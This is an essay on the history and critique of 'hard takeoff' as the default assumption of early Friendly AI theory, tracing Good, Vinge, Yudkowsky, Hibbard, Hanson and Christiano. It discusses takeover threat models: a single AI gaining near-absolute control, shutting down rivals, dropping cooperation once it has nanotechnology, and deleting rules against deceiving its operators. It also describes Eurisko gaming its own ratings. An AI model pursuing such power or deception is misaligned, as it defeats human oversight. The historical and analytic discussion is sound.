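# Hard Takeoff as the Default Assumption of Early Friendly AI Theory, and the Case Against It

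## What hard takeoff, seed AI and Friendly AI mean

In a hard takeoff, an artificial intelligence would go from human ability, or less, to ability far beyond any human's within days or hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, assumed this as the default case when he described how to build a very powerful AI that would be good for people. Critics have argued ever since that a slower transition, spread over many companies and countries, was more likely. Some add that a hard takeoff, even if possible, got more attention than it deserved.

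Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The nonprofit was first meant to speed up the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky soon began to worry about what such an AI might do, and from 2005 the institute worked mainly on the risks, which most scientists in the field ignored at the time. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In June 2001, the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length text whose long glossary is the best guide to what Yudkowsky meant by his terms at the time.

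Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is in fact behaving that way. Friendly behaviour benefits humans and does not harm them, and the term applies to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. His definition doesn't specify a method, so a Friendly AI need not have a copy of the human instincts for friendship. It also sets no upper limit on the AI's power. An AI running a city's traffic should do whatever is Friendly for a traffic controller, and if someone put the same AI in charge of all the matter in a solar system, it should do whatever is Friendly in that job.

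A seed AI is an AI that programmers design to understand and improve itself, and so to become better at improving itself. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Humans build only the first version. In *The Plan to Singularity*, another of his early texts, Yudkowsky wanted a seed "initially dumber than human" that could redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to do it again.

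The nearest thing to a working seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as small pieces of code. Some of these rules spliced and altered other rules, including the rules that did the altering. One such change turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Many of the altered rules crashed, and the program discarded them and carried on. Yudkowsky counted Eurisko as a first attempt at a seed AI, though one with no general intelligence.

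His glossary illustrates one sense of "Friendly AI" with a sentence that also uses "hard takeoff": "The first AI to undergo a hard takeoff had better be a Friendly AI."

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The core argument was 36 years old by then. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first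 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Good's passage doesn't specify how fast machines would improve, although the word "explosion" suggests rapid improvement. The argument only shows that each machine could design a better successor. It leaves open how much better the successor would be and whether designing it would take an afternoon or a decade. It also doesn't imply that the whole process would happen inside one machine or laboratory.

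Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, added the idea that the change would be fast. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to it: AI proper, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge called its arrival the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already reported John von Neumann using "singularity" about technical progress in the 1950s, though Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

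In 1993, Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, because their trials take place in the world itself. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as big a break with the human past as humans were with the animals. He thought the resulting runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. For his shortest figure, changes "in a matter of hours", he pointed to Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", which is about intelligent cells and has no AI takeoff in it. The analogy supports the claim that change would be much faster than before, but gives no reason to expect it to take hours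 rather than years.

### Where the phrase came from

The 1993 essay describes the runaway but does not contain the term "hard takeoff", which was in use by September 1998. That year the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people, including Good, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and thirteen contributed. Vinge replied, and a two-week argument followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. Hanson (1998) was already praising Vinge's replies on 7 September in *Singularity discussion has begun*.

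In those replies Vinge warned that a "hard take-off" during an arms race might be an extinction event. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, a "soft takeoff", which he called "ever so much safer". He used both phrases without defining them, which suggests that his readers already knew them and that he may not have coined them. One commentator, the philosopher Max More, had criticized the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks once superhuman intelligence existed.

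A few days later, Vinge (1998) used the terms in *Singularity* to divide the future "for planning purposes" into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. On 17 September, in a post to the same list, Yudkowsky (1998) was still contrasting a "Strong" Singularity with a "Soft" one. By 2001, his glossary had an entry for "hard takeoff".

The metaphor is an aircraft leaving the ground. A later blog post, *Better word than "singularity"*, recommended "the takeoff" as a name for the whole event, partly because people who studied the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs.

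### How short is hard?

Writers agree that a hard takeoff is fast and a soft one is slow, but they disagree on much else, including how long a hard takeoff lasts. In one book, Yudkowsky gave the duration as days or hours in the glossary and as "weeks or hours" in a table of assumptions. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested less than 100 hours. On the wiki of LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of the later debate, the definition of "hard" extends to months. Bostrom added a middle category in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on the world economy instead of on timing the AI.

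| Source | Hard or fast | Moderate | Soft or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 glossary | Days or hours | | Not defined |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 table | Weeks or hours, to superintelligence | | Months or years, to "transhumanity" |
| Vinge, 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious precursors | | Years |
| LessWrong wiki | Minutes, days or months | | Years or decades |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Minutes, hours or days | Months or years | Decades or centuries |
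| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in one year with no complete four-year doubling before it | | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one |

In the 2001 table, a slow takeoff ends at transhumanity, which for Yudkowsky meant ability substantially above the human level, while a hard takeoff ends at superintelligence, which meant ability enormously above it. His glossary also allows a hard takeoff to begin below human level. A hard takeoff therefore means a larger increase in ability in less time.

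An AI that reaches human level on 1 January and becomes superintelligent on 31 December has a slow takeoff by the 2001 table and a moderate one by Bostrom's scheme. On Christiano's test, the answer depends on how fast the world economy grew in the years before. If output had been growing at 3 percent a year and the superintelligence then doubled it within twelve months, the takeoff would be fast, because four years at 3 percent raise output by less than 13 percent, far short of a doubling. If weaker AI systems had already pushed growth to 20 percent a year for four years, output would have doubled before the superintelligence arrived, and the takeoff would be slow.

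Output can also be a misleading measure of how steadily the technology is advancing. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the AI part begins at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest stays constant. After four years, total output is up by only about a quarter, but over the next two years it quadruples. No four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate.

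"Slow" is also misleading, because people take it to mean "a long time from now". Christiano meant something close to the opposite. In a passage that Yudkowsky later criticized in a long written exchange with him, he wrote that on his view "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Useful but imperfect systems would spread through the economy and speed up further research before anything superhuman existed, so a "slow" takeoff could finish at an earlier date than a "fast" one. For this reason some writers prefer "smooth" and "sharp", which describe the shape of the curve without implying a date. Others care more about duration, since a smooth takeoff can still be over in a few months, and they would rather name two milestones and estimate the time between them.

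### Four claims in one phrase

A hard takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky made his default is really four claims about the world:

- Sudden start: at some point AI capability jumps far above where the earlier trend would have put it.
- Growing returns: each improvement makes the next one easier, so progress feeds on itself.
- Short clock time: the climb from human level to superintelligence takes days or hours.
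- One winner: it all happens inside a single project or system, which ends up more powerful than the rest of the world. The slang word "foom", from the later debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, usually carries this claim as well.

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others, and many people have. But the claims are easy to conflate, and several of the definitions above do so. Vinge's 2005 version includes both "without obvious precursors" and the 100 hours, and the LessWrong wiki makes a hard takeoff "local" by definition.

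Christiano accepts growing returns but rejects a sudden start. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, he thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff because he expects the feedback to build up gradually. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human researchers may produce leaps big enough for a sudden start before recursive self-improvement gets going, in which case growing returns would not be the cause.

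Growing returns don't determine how long a takeoff lasts either. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes half as long as the one before. With this same feedback, the whole infinite series takes two days if the first doubling takes one day, and twenty years if the first takes ten. The LessWrong wiki says the steps might be long because the learning method may be too demanding for the available hardware, or because the AI may have to wait for events in the outside world to learn from them.

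Vinge did not assume a single winner. When he ranked the possibilities in 1998, he put first a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning one that came out of a great many small connected systems. Yudkowsky also treated the question separately in his 2013 monograph on the intelligence explosion, in a section on local versus distributed explosions. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about this question. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Hanson expected it to come more gradually and from many places at once.

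Mixed cases are possible too. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a world that changes gradually until AI has somewhat less than human general intelligence. Then one system crosses a threshold and quickly pulls far ahead of the others. People in the early years would have good evidence for a soft takeoff, but they could infer little from it about the later stage.

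## How Creating Friendly AI made hard takeoff its default

Yudkowsky's default combined growing returns, a very short clock time and a single winner. He gave his reasons in two short sections near the start of *Creating Friendly AI*, one on what a designer should prepare for, however unlikely, and one on what he expected to happen.

### The toll bridge

Yudkowsky started from the word "conservative", which can mean opposite things to a forecaster and an engineer. His example was a toll bridge. If the best guess is 10,000 vehicles a day, a conservative revenue estimate assumes 5,000, while a conservative load estimate assumes 100,000, most of them fifteen-ton trucks. Neither the forecaster nor the engineer has to believe the number, because guessing too low on revenue leaves spare money and guessing too high on load leaves a bridge that is stronger than it needed to be.

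Futurists, like accountants, try not to overclaim, so they assume that AI will improve slowly and keep depending on people. Yudkowsky wanted the designer of a Friendly AI to think like an engineer instead. When choosing whether to discuss an AI that runs a city's traffic with human help or one that has its own advanced nanotechnology, the designer should lean towards the more powerful AI. A design that stays Friendly with nanotechnology will probably stay Friendly when it controls traffic lights, but the reverse may not be true. Yudkowsky compared this to a minivan driving over a bridge built for tanks. He added that the choice of scenario should depend on the stakes as well as the probabilities.

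None of this requires a hard takeoff to be likely. Engineers don't expect the bridge to fill up with trucks.

### What a designer has to suppose

Yudkowsky set out the two kinds of caution side by side in a table, which reads as follows in shortened form.

| Subject | Cautious for a futurist | Cautious for a Friendly AI designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help or real-world operations | Rapid and self-directed |
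| Where takeoff can begin | Near human-level intelligence | In a self-modifying system without general intelligence |
| Speed | Months or years to transhumanity | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Changes Friendliness must survive | Minor | Drastic |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation | The AI has its own strong nanotechnology |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

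If an AI improves itself rapidly and directs the process itself, the programmers can't inspect each version before the next one replaces it. The AI may also gain no new experience of the world between versions. Whatever keeps it Friendly therefore has to be part of the AI and keep working as the AI changes.

The designer also makes a stranger assumption, that takeoff could begin in a program nobody would call intelligent. Eurisko, Lenat's collection of self-altering rules, was roughly this type of program, though it never took off. If such a program could take off, researchers who waited to add safeguards until an AI seemed as clever as a person would add them too late. But if the system was stupid enough when it took off, Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training could give it lasting mental structures.

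A takeoff lasting "weeks or hours" takes away the time researchers would need for repairs. Over several years, they could notice a bad tendency in the AI, argue about its cause and try a correction, but they might not notice it at all if the takeoff lasted an afternoon.

The AI may also replace its architecture, its picture of the world and its philosophy along the way. A programmer might add a line of code that forbids the AI to deceive its operators, but an AI that fully understands its own goal system can delete that line whenever it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky concluded that a correction would persist only if it became part of the AI's own beliefs about its goals, giving the AI a reason to copy it into the next version.

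Strong nanotechnology means machines that can build almost anything from the molecules up. Without it, an AI has to get its electricity, chips and repairs from people, which gives it a reason to cooperate with them whatever its final goals are. If the AI had strong nanotechnology, it would no longer need suppliers. Game-theoretic arguments for why rough equals should cooperate would then stop applying, so the designer can't rely on them.

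The last assumption rules out only unrecoverable mistakes in the first version to surpass human ability. Yudkowsky called programmer error "nearly certain" and wanted an architecture that could tolerate it.

Only one of these six assumptions is about duration, and several of the others could hold in a slow takeoff. An AI might take ten years to reach superintelligence and still end up with its own nanotechnology. Its owners might also refuse to shut down a system that was making them rich. Showing that takeoff will be slow therefore removes the time pressure but doesn't necessarily refute the other assumptions.

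### Where engineering caution points the other way

A second table in the same section lists more of Yudkowsky's paired assumptions, such as reliable hardware against faulty hardware, and an AI whose thoughts people can read against one that could hide them. One pair is a single AI against many diverse AIs, possibly with their own society or even evolution. Yudkowsky marked the single AI as the nonconservative choice. Many AIs are the harder case for a designer, because one unFriendly AI among millions might be enough to do severe damage.

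Yet Yudkowsky's default scenario assumes a single AI. The toll-bridge argument can't justify that assumption, and by his own reckoning counts against it, so the expectation of a single winner has to rest on a forecast.

Caution alone can't determine how extreme a scenario to design for. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a designer can always make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. In his example, an engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic, but would never finish the bridge if the figure were a million times. Choosing a multiple requires some idea of how much traffic is plausible. So the design argument holds even if hard takeoff is unlikely, but it still needs a reason to treat hard takeoff as a case worth designing for.

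### The forecast

In the section after the tables, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured a very powerful AI and an extremely rapid takeoff partly because this was the conservative assumption and the one with the highest stakes, but also because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". A few lines later, he made it the planning default, writing that "the scenario I treat as 'default' is a singular 'seed' AI". This AI designs its own improvements, becomes superintelligent and develops advanced technology, including nanotechnology, by the fastest physically possible route.

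*Creating Friendly AI* claimed that the first self-modifying AI to pass well beyond human ability would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical control over the world. It called this potential unavoidable and a direct consequence of how fast self-improvement could go. In this argument, there is a single winner because takeoff is short. If takeoff lasted twenty years, other projects would have time to catch up, and the conclusion would need some other support.

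The forecast of a hard takeoff and the decision to design for one depend on different evidence. Measurements suggesting that AI progress is gradual would weaken the forecast, but an engineer could still design for a sudden takeoff. The weak point of the design argument is its claim that a design fit for the hardest case is also fit for easier ones. If a slow takeoff brought its own dangers, a design for a fast takeoff might fail in a slow one, even if a fast takeoff was more likely.

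*Creating Friendly AI* contains little argument for the forecast itself. At the start of the chapter, Yudkowsky listed recursive self-improvement, the option of adding computing power, and the fact that transistors switch faster than neurons. His glossary uses the example of a neuron firing 200 times a second, while processors at the time ran at millions or billions of cycles a second. A processor running at one billion cycles a second has a clock five million times faster than that neuron, but nobody knew how many cycles a thought would need, so the ratio doesn't show how much faster an AI would think. From the list, Yudkowsky concluded only that AIs might "possibly" improve enormously, and very quickly by human standards, so a forecast of "most likely" needs further argument.

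For that, he sent readers to the "Seed AI" section of *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a 2001 companion text that supplied the book's theory of AI. His glossary entry for "hard takeoff" cites the same section. The passage he quoted from the end of it is about what should happen after the climb. There, the purpose of AI beyond human ability is to create a "Transition Guide", an entity that can develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through to whatever comes next. The passage assumes that such an AI would get to nanotechnology first.

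*Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 message to the Extropians list that is almost certainly by Yudkowsky, better explains why he expected a fast takeoff. It describes the path of a seed AI as "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Each gain in intelligence makes the AI more efficient. If the extra efficiency is enough to produce the next gain, the process continues; otherwise, the AI gets stuck until people improve it or give it more computing power. On this view, slow, steady progress is the least natural outcome because it needs a balance between the two.

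The same post concedes that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the "snap" in slow motion. The argument is therefore about the shape of the curve and doesn't specify how many hours the snap would take.

### Guidelines, and a dispute about speed

The Singularity Institute turned its theory into advice in the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, for which *Creating Friendly AI* was the background. Yudkowsky said the guidelines included features that AI projects might need "in the near future" so that later, more powerful versions would be compatible with Friendliness. This assumes that an early research project could grow into something very powerful.

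Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, attacked the guidelines in May 2003 in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He singled out recommendations on how an AI should handle changes to its highest goal, take account of its programmers' intentions, and model the process that created it. These are instructions for building a goal system, and a designer could want all of them in a slow takeoff too. Hibbard complained that crucial words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" were not rigorously defined, so rich organizations could define them to suit themselves. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to companies and governments rather than on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop.

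*Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. During the argument that followed on the SL4 mailing list, Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. He divided the list into people who thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, through a radical insight in AI design and one system's self-improvement, and people who expected a gradual approach. He wrote that regulation and careful peer review might help in a gradual approach, while much of what the institute was saying mattered more in a hard takeoff. He himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he said wasn't much comfort.

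In his reply, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), Hibbard expected a slower takeoff, with years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and a rapid rise to very high levels of intelligence. He thought the first intelligent machines might themselves be decades away, and that no research at the time was making real progress in connecting symbols to experience. In his example, a machine can't reason well about horses unless the word is tied to the sight, sound, smell and touch of them.

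His reasons for a long middle period were different. He expected hard technical problems to remain after the first signs of machine intelligence, and he thought that using intelligence well takes judgement that comes only from experience. People need decades to mature, and higher animals generally take longer than lower ones, so a superintelligent machine might learn faster than a person and still have much more to learn. Like Vinge's analogy with evolution, this one suggests a direction but doesn't show whether a machine's education would take ten years or ten days. But it does account for the time an AI might have to spend dealing with the world outside its own code, which designers following the 2001 table would leave out.

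Hibbard still accepted that the final rise would be fast. His picture is close to the mixed case of a gradual approach followed by a sharp climb. He concluded that voters would demand regulation if the gradual part lasted long enough for the public to notice, and that there would be no point in worrying about regulation if the whole process was too quick for governments to react.

Others in the same circle preferred a slow takeoff but did not necessarily predict one. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as people who thought a soft takeoff would be safer and easier to engineer. This list shouldn't be taken to mean that all three disagreed with Yudkowsky's forecast, since Vinge hoped for a slow transition but expected a fast one.

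### The assumption goes unargued in 2004

A year after the dispute, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised Yudkowsky's account of what a Friendly AI should try to do. The AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky offered no new argument about takeoff speed. He said his project had to solve the technical problems and set a superintelligence in motion before anybody else threw together a system that could do nothing but improve itself. Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, kept making such a careless system easier to build.

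One of the "previously asked questions" at the end of the 2004 proposal is where such an AI would get its power. Yudkowsky replied that a really powerful optimization process is not a god but "could tear apart a god like tinfoil", and then referred readers to an introduction to the Singularity and to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Most of that paper is a theory of how a general intelligence is put together, in five levels from code up to deliberation. Readers who started with the proposal would have found that it assumed the scenario and left the argument for it to other texts.

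The proposal needs less than a full hard takeoff. Yudkowsky said programmers could write and adjust the first version "over years" before it took on the task of rewriting itself entirely. The definition of humanity's wishes would be the same whether the later self-improvement took ten years or ten hours. But the plan does require that one system end up able to act for everyone, and that its makers at some point start it and step back for good. If a thousand AIs of similar strength shared the world, a single one carrying out humanity's combined wishes would have to bargain with the others. The proposal depends mainly on the claim that there will be one winner, which the 2001 tables had treated as the easier case for a designer.

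### Three reasons in 2006

Yudkowsky repeated the argument for a wider readership in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He dated the draft 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006), and Oxford University Press published it in a collection on global catastrophes edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (Yudkowsky 2008). He thanked Goertzel, Hibbard and Hanson, among others, for comments, so three people who pictured takeoff differently had seen the argument before it was published.

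Yudkowsky used a bridge in 2001 to discuss which load to plan for, but his 2006 chapter uses one to discuss picking a design whose behaviour somebody can vouch for. Civil engineers can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will hold thirty-ton vehicles, but they don't need to, because they can choose a design that they understand and build it with a margin of safety.

He then gave three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could jump by an arbitrarily large amount. Two go back to 2001. It was the conservative assumption, and such jumps seemed probable to him in the real world. His new reason was that the assumption discourages proposals to build an AI without really understanding it. That may be a good effect, but it isn't evidence about takeoff, because the assumption would discourage such proposals just as well if it were false.

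Yudkowsky also added a qualification that the 2001 tables lack. If he found a problem where slow improvement was the more dangerous case, he would demand a plan that could survive an AI staying near human level for years. He declined to give narrow confidence intervals for any of this. At least in principle, the conservative assumption was now whichever speed was worse for the plan in question, which was not always the faster one.

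The chapter argues for large jumps as well as assuming them, partly by comparison with nuclear fission and partly from how people picture intelligence. Most of us place a village idiot at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other. For Yudkowsky, that whole range is a small dot on a scale that runs from amoebas to humans. An AI climbing this longer scale at a constant rate could look stupid for years and then pass from the idiot to Einstein in a very short time. Observers would see a jump even though the AI's pace had never changed. This is a good reason to expect surprise near the human level, but a weaker reason to expect the AI to cross the human range in hours, since that depends on how fast it was already climbing.

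His account also allowed for a single winner without a hard takeoff. He used the term "first-mover effect" for any situation where the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. One example is self-improvement that reaches superintelligence within weeks. In another, two AIs are almost equally advanced, but one gets nanotechnology a few hours before the other and uses the lead to shut its rival down. The winner's advantage in that case comes from what it can build, so both AIs could have taken years to reach that point.

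### The soft-takeoff "keyhole"

By the end of 2008 Yudkowsky was defending the forecast directly, in his public debate with Hanson. In the blog post *Hard Takeoff* he argued that real self-improvement would be full of jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and that feeding improvements back into the improver would amplify even small irregularities. He didn't think anyone could calculate the path, but he argued that a soft takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. His 1998 post had used the same reasoning, that the process should either run away or get stuck and that anything in between would be a coincidence.

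A reader objected in the comments that this was inconsistent. If the path is too irregular to calculate, the right conclusion might be "I don't know what will happen", which would leave a soft takeoff as open as a hard one. The objection is strong but not decisive, because a person can be unable to say where a ball will land and still be confident that it will miss a small hole. But that confidence depends on knowing that the hole is small, and the keyhole image assumes this about soft takeoff. Whether it is small depends on how returns to self-improvement behave, and on whether anything outside the AI, such as experiments or the supply of chips, would hold the pace steady.

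## Whether self-improvement would begin with a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's keyhole argument treats self-improvement as either running away or getting stuck, with a threshold between the two. If AI research crossed that threshold without anyone noticing, AI might improve at an ordinary pace for decades and then suddenly improve much faster.

### The threshold and the atomic pile

Suppose an AI makes 100 improvements to its own design, and these make it just capable enough to find 50 more, which lead to another 25, and so on. The process stops after about 200 improvements. Now suppose the first 100 lead to 110 more. The next round brings 121, and by the fiftieth round the AI is finding more than 10,000 at a time. The only difference is the average number of further improvements each one leads to. The AI stalls if that average is below one and keeps improving if it is above one.

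*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Their "pile" was a stack of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that split a uranium atom released more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. Adding uranium raised k because a neutron had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, as they added the 57th.

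They then drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time the count had risen about 16,000-fold.

In that pile k was 1.0006. The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without the late neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

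An AI's improvements could be prompt or delayed too. Rewriting its own code or renting more computers might take hours, while a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above one for prompt improvements. He contrasted it with a "fizzle", where k is below one, and a "combustion", where k is slightly above one and AI gradually speeds up a world economy that still does most of the research. So AI could cross the threshold without a hard takeoff, just as Fermi's pile crossed it and then climbed at a pace people could follow.

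Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison is inexact in several ways. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, but nobody can calculate k for an AI. Improvements also vary more than neutrons do, so k may fall below one again once an AI has used up the easy ones. On the other hand, an AI with goals might find its way around whatever was holding it back, which a uranium pile cannot do.

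There were also signs that the pile was nearing criticality, because each time Fermi's team pulled the rod out further, the neutron count settled at a higher level. Suppose human researchers supply a steady stream of improvements and each improvement leads to k more, with k below 1. Total progress is then 1/(1 − k) times what the humans contribute, which is double at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. A laboratory that approached the threshold of k = 1 gradually would see its research speed up enormously beforehand, but one whose next design took k from 0.5 to 1.5 in a single step would have seen only a doubling. A sudden start therefore depends on k rising in large steps, or rising so fast that earlier chains of improvements don't have time to finish.

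### Eurisko and Engelbart

Eurisko, which Lenat wrote at Stanford around 1980, could alter its own rules but still stalled. Its best-known success came in 1981, in a national tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, where players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships. Eurisko ran simulated battles, kept the rules of thumb that led to good fleets, and arrived at a swarm of small, slow, heavily armed ships. It won, although Lenat had never played the game, and won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules.

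Lenat gave Eurisko a lot of help. By his own account, he went through the results after about every twelve hours of computing, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40. Some of the program's changes also damaged its ability to judge itself. One rule earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever another rule did well, and Lenat had to prevent the program from changing part of its code.

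Eurisko eventually stopped making useful discoveries. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In the 2008 debate, Hanson agreed with Lenat that programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge, and that people overrated clever architecture. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets a person skip most of the bad options, and that access to its own rules was of little use without it.

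One stalled program isn't enough evidence to tell which of them was right, but the answer matters for predicting how a takeoff would start. If k rises with knowledge, it should rise gradually, because people add knowledge piece by piece. If it depends on insight instead, one better design might take an AI from well below the threshold to well above it.

Hanson gave a second example in posts from November 2008 that appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so well that it stays closed until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early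 1970s, and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson attributed this to a tool's need for "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that the most important factor was how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The mouse may have saved Engelbart's programmers some time, but it did not change their brains. An AI that rewrites its own learning method would not have that limit, though it might need thousands of small insights to do this well.

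### Apes, humans and what evolution selected for

The main evidence from nature for a sudden start is the human species. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees a few million years ago. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, with few known differences in basic design, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, but they can also design spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind can add many abilities at once. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an outline of the dispute, describes this as the idea that intelligence may have some "secret sauce". An AI project that found it might go from something like an ape to something like a human civilization in one research step.

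Christiano's main reply, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would change the world almost as much. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short summary of that essay, he called the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against his view. If the worse version were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and a fast takeoff would be likely.

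But he argued that evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities that later made humans powerful. Natural selection favours traits that help individuals leave offspring, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, however much the group gains. Simple changes that would have made apes better at science or at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful abilities and keep testing for them, so they should find such changes early, when each one adds only a little.

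This weakens the evidence for a jump but provides little evidence for smooth progress. In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that the small change with the large effect still exists among possible mind designs. A different search might or might not find other useful designs first.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Ngo gave a 50 percent probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought the first claim was obviously true, since humans evolved somehow. If so, only the claim about developers remains in doubt.

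His doubts have some historical support. Researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) set out their limits, but nearly all advanced AI is now based on neural networks. Ngo also pointed out that people design modern AI only at a high level, while an automatic training process fills in the details. Developers may have to train on whatever they can measure and hope that this also produces the abilities they want. AI development would then resemble evolution more than Christiano's argument allows.

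Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes a comparison often used to argue that AI will undergo a "sharp left turn", a sudden, broad gain in abilities. The comparison is that evolution built brains that could learn far faster than evolution could change them, and that AI training will likewise produce a faster learner inside the AI. Pope replies that most of what early humans learned died with them, so later generations gained enormously once people could pass on their knowledge. He argues that AI training already stores what it learns in the model, so this particular gain is no longer available.

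### How much of the human lead is culture?

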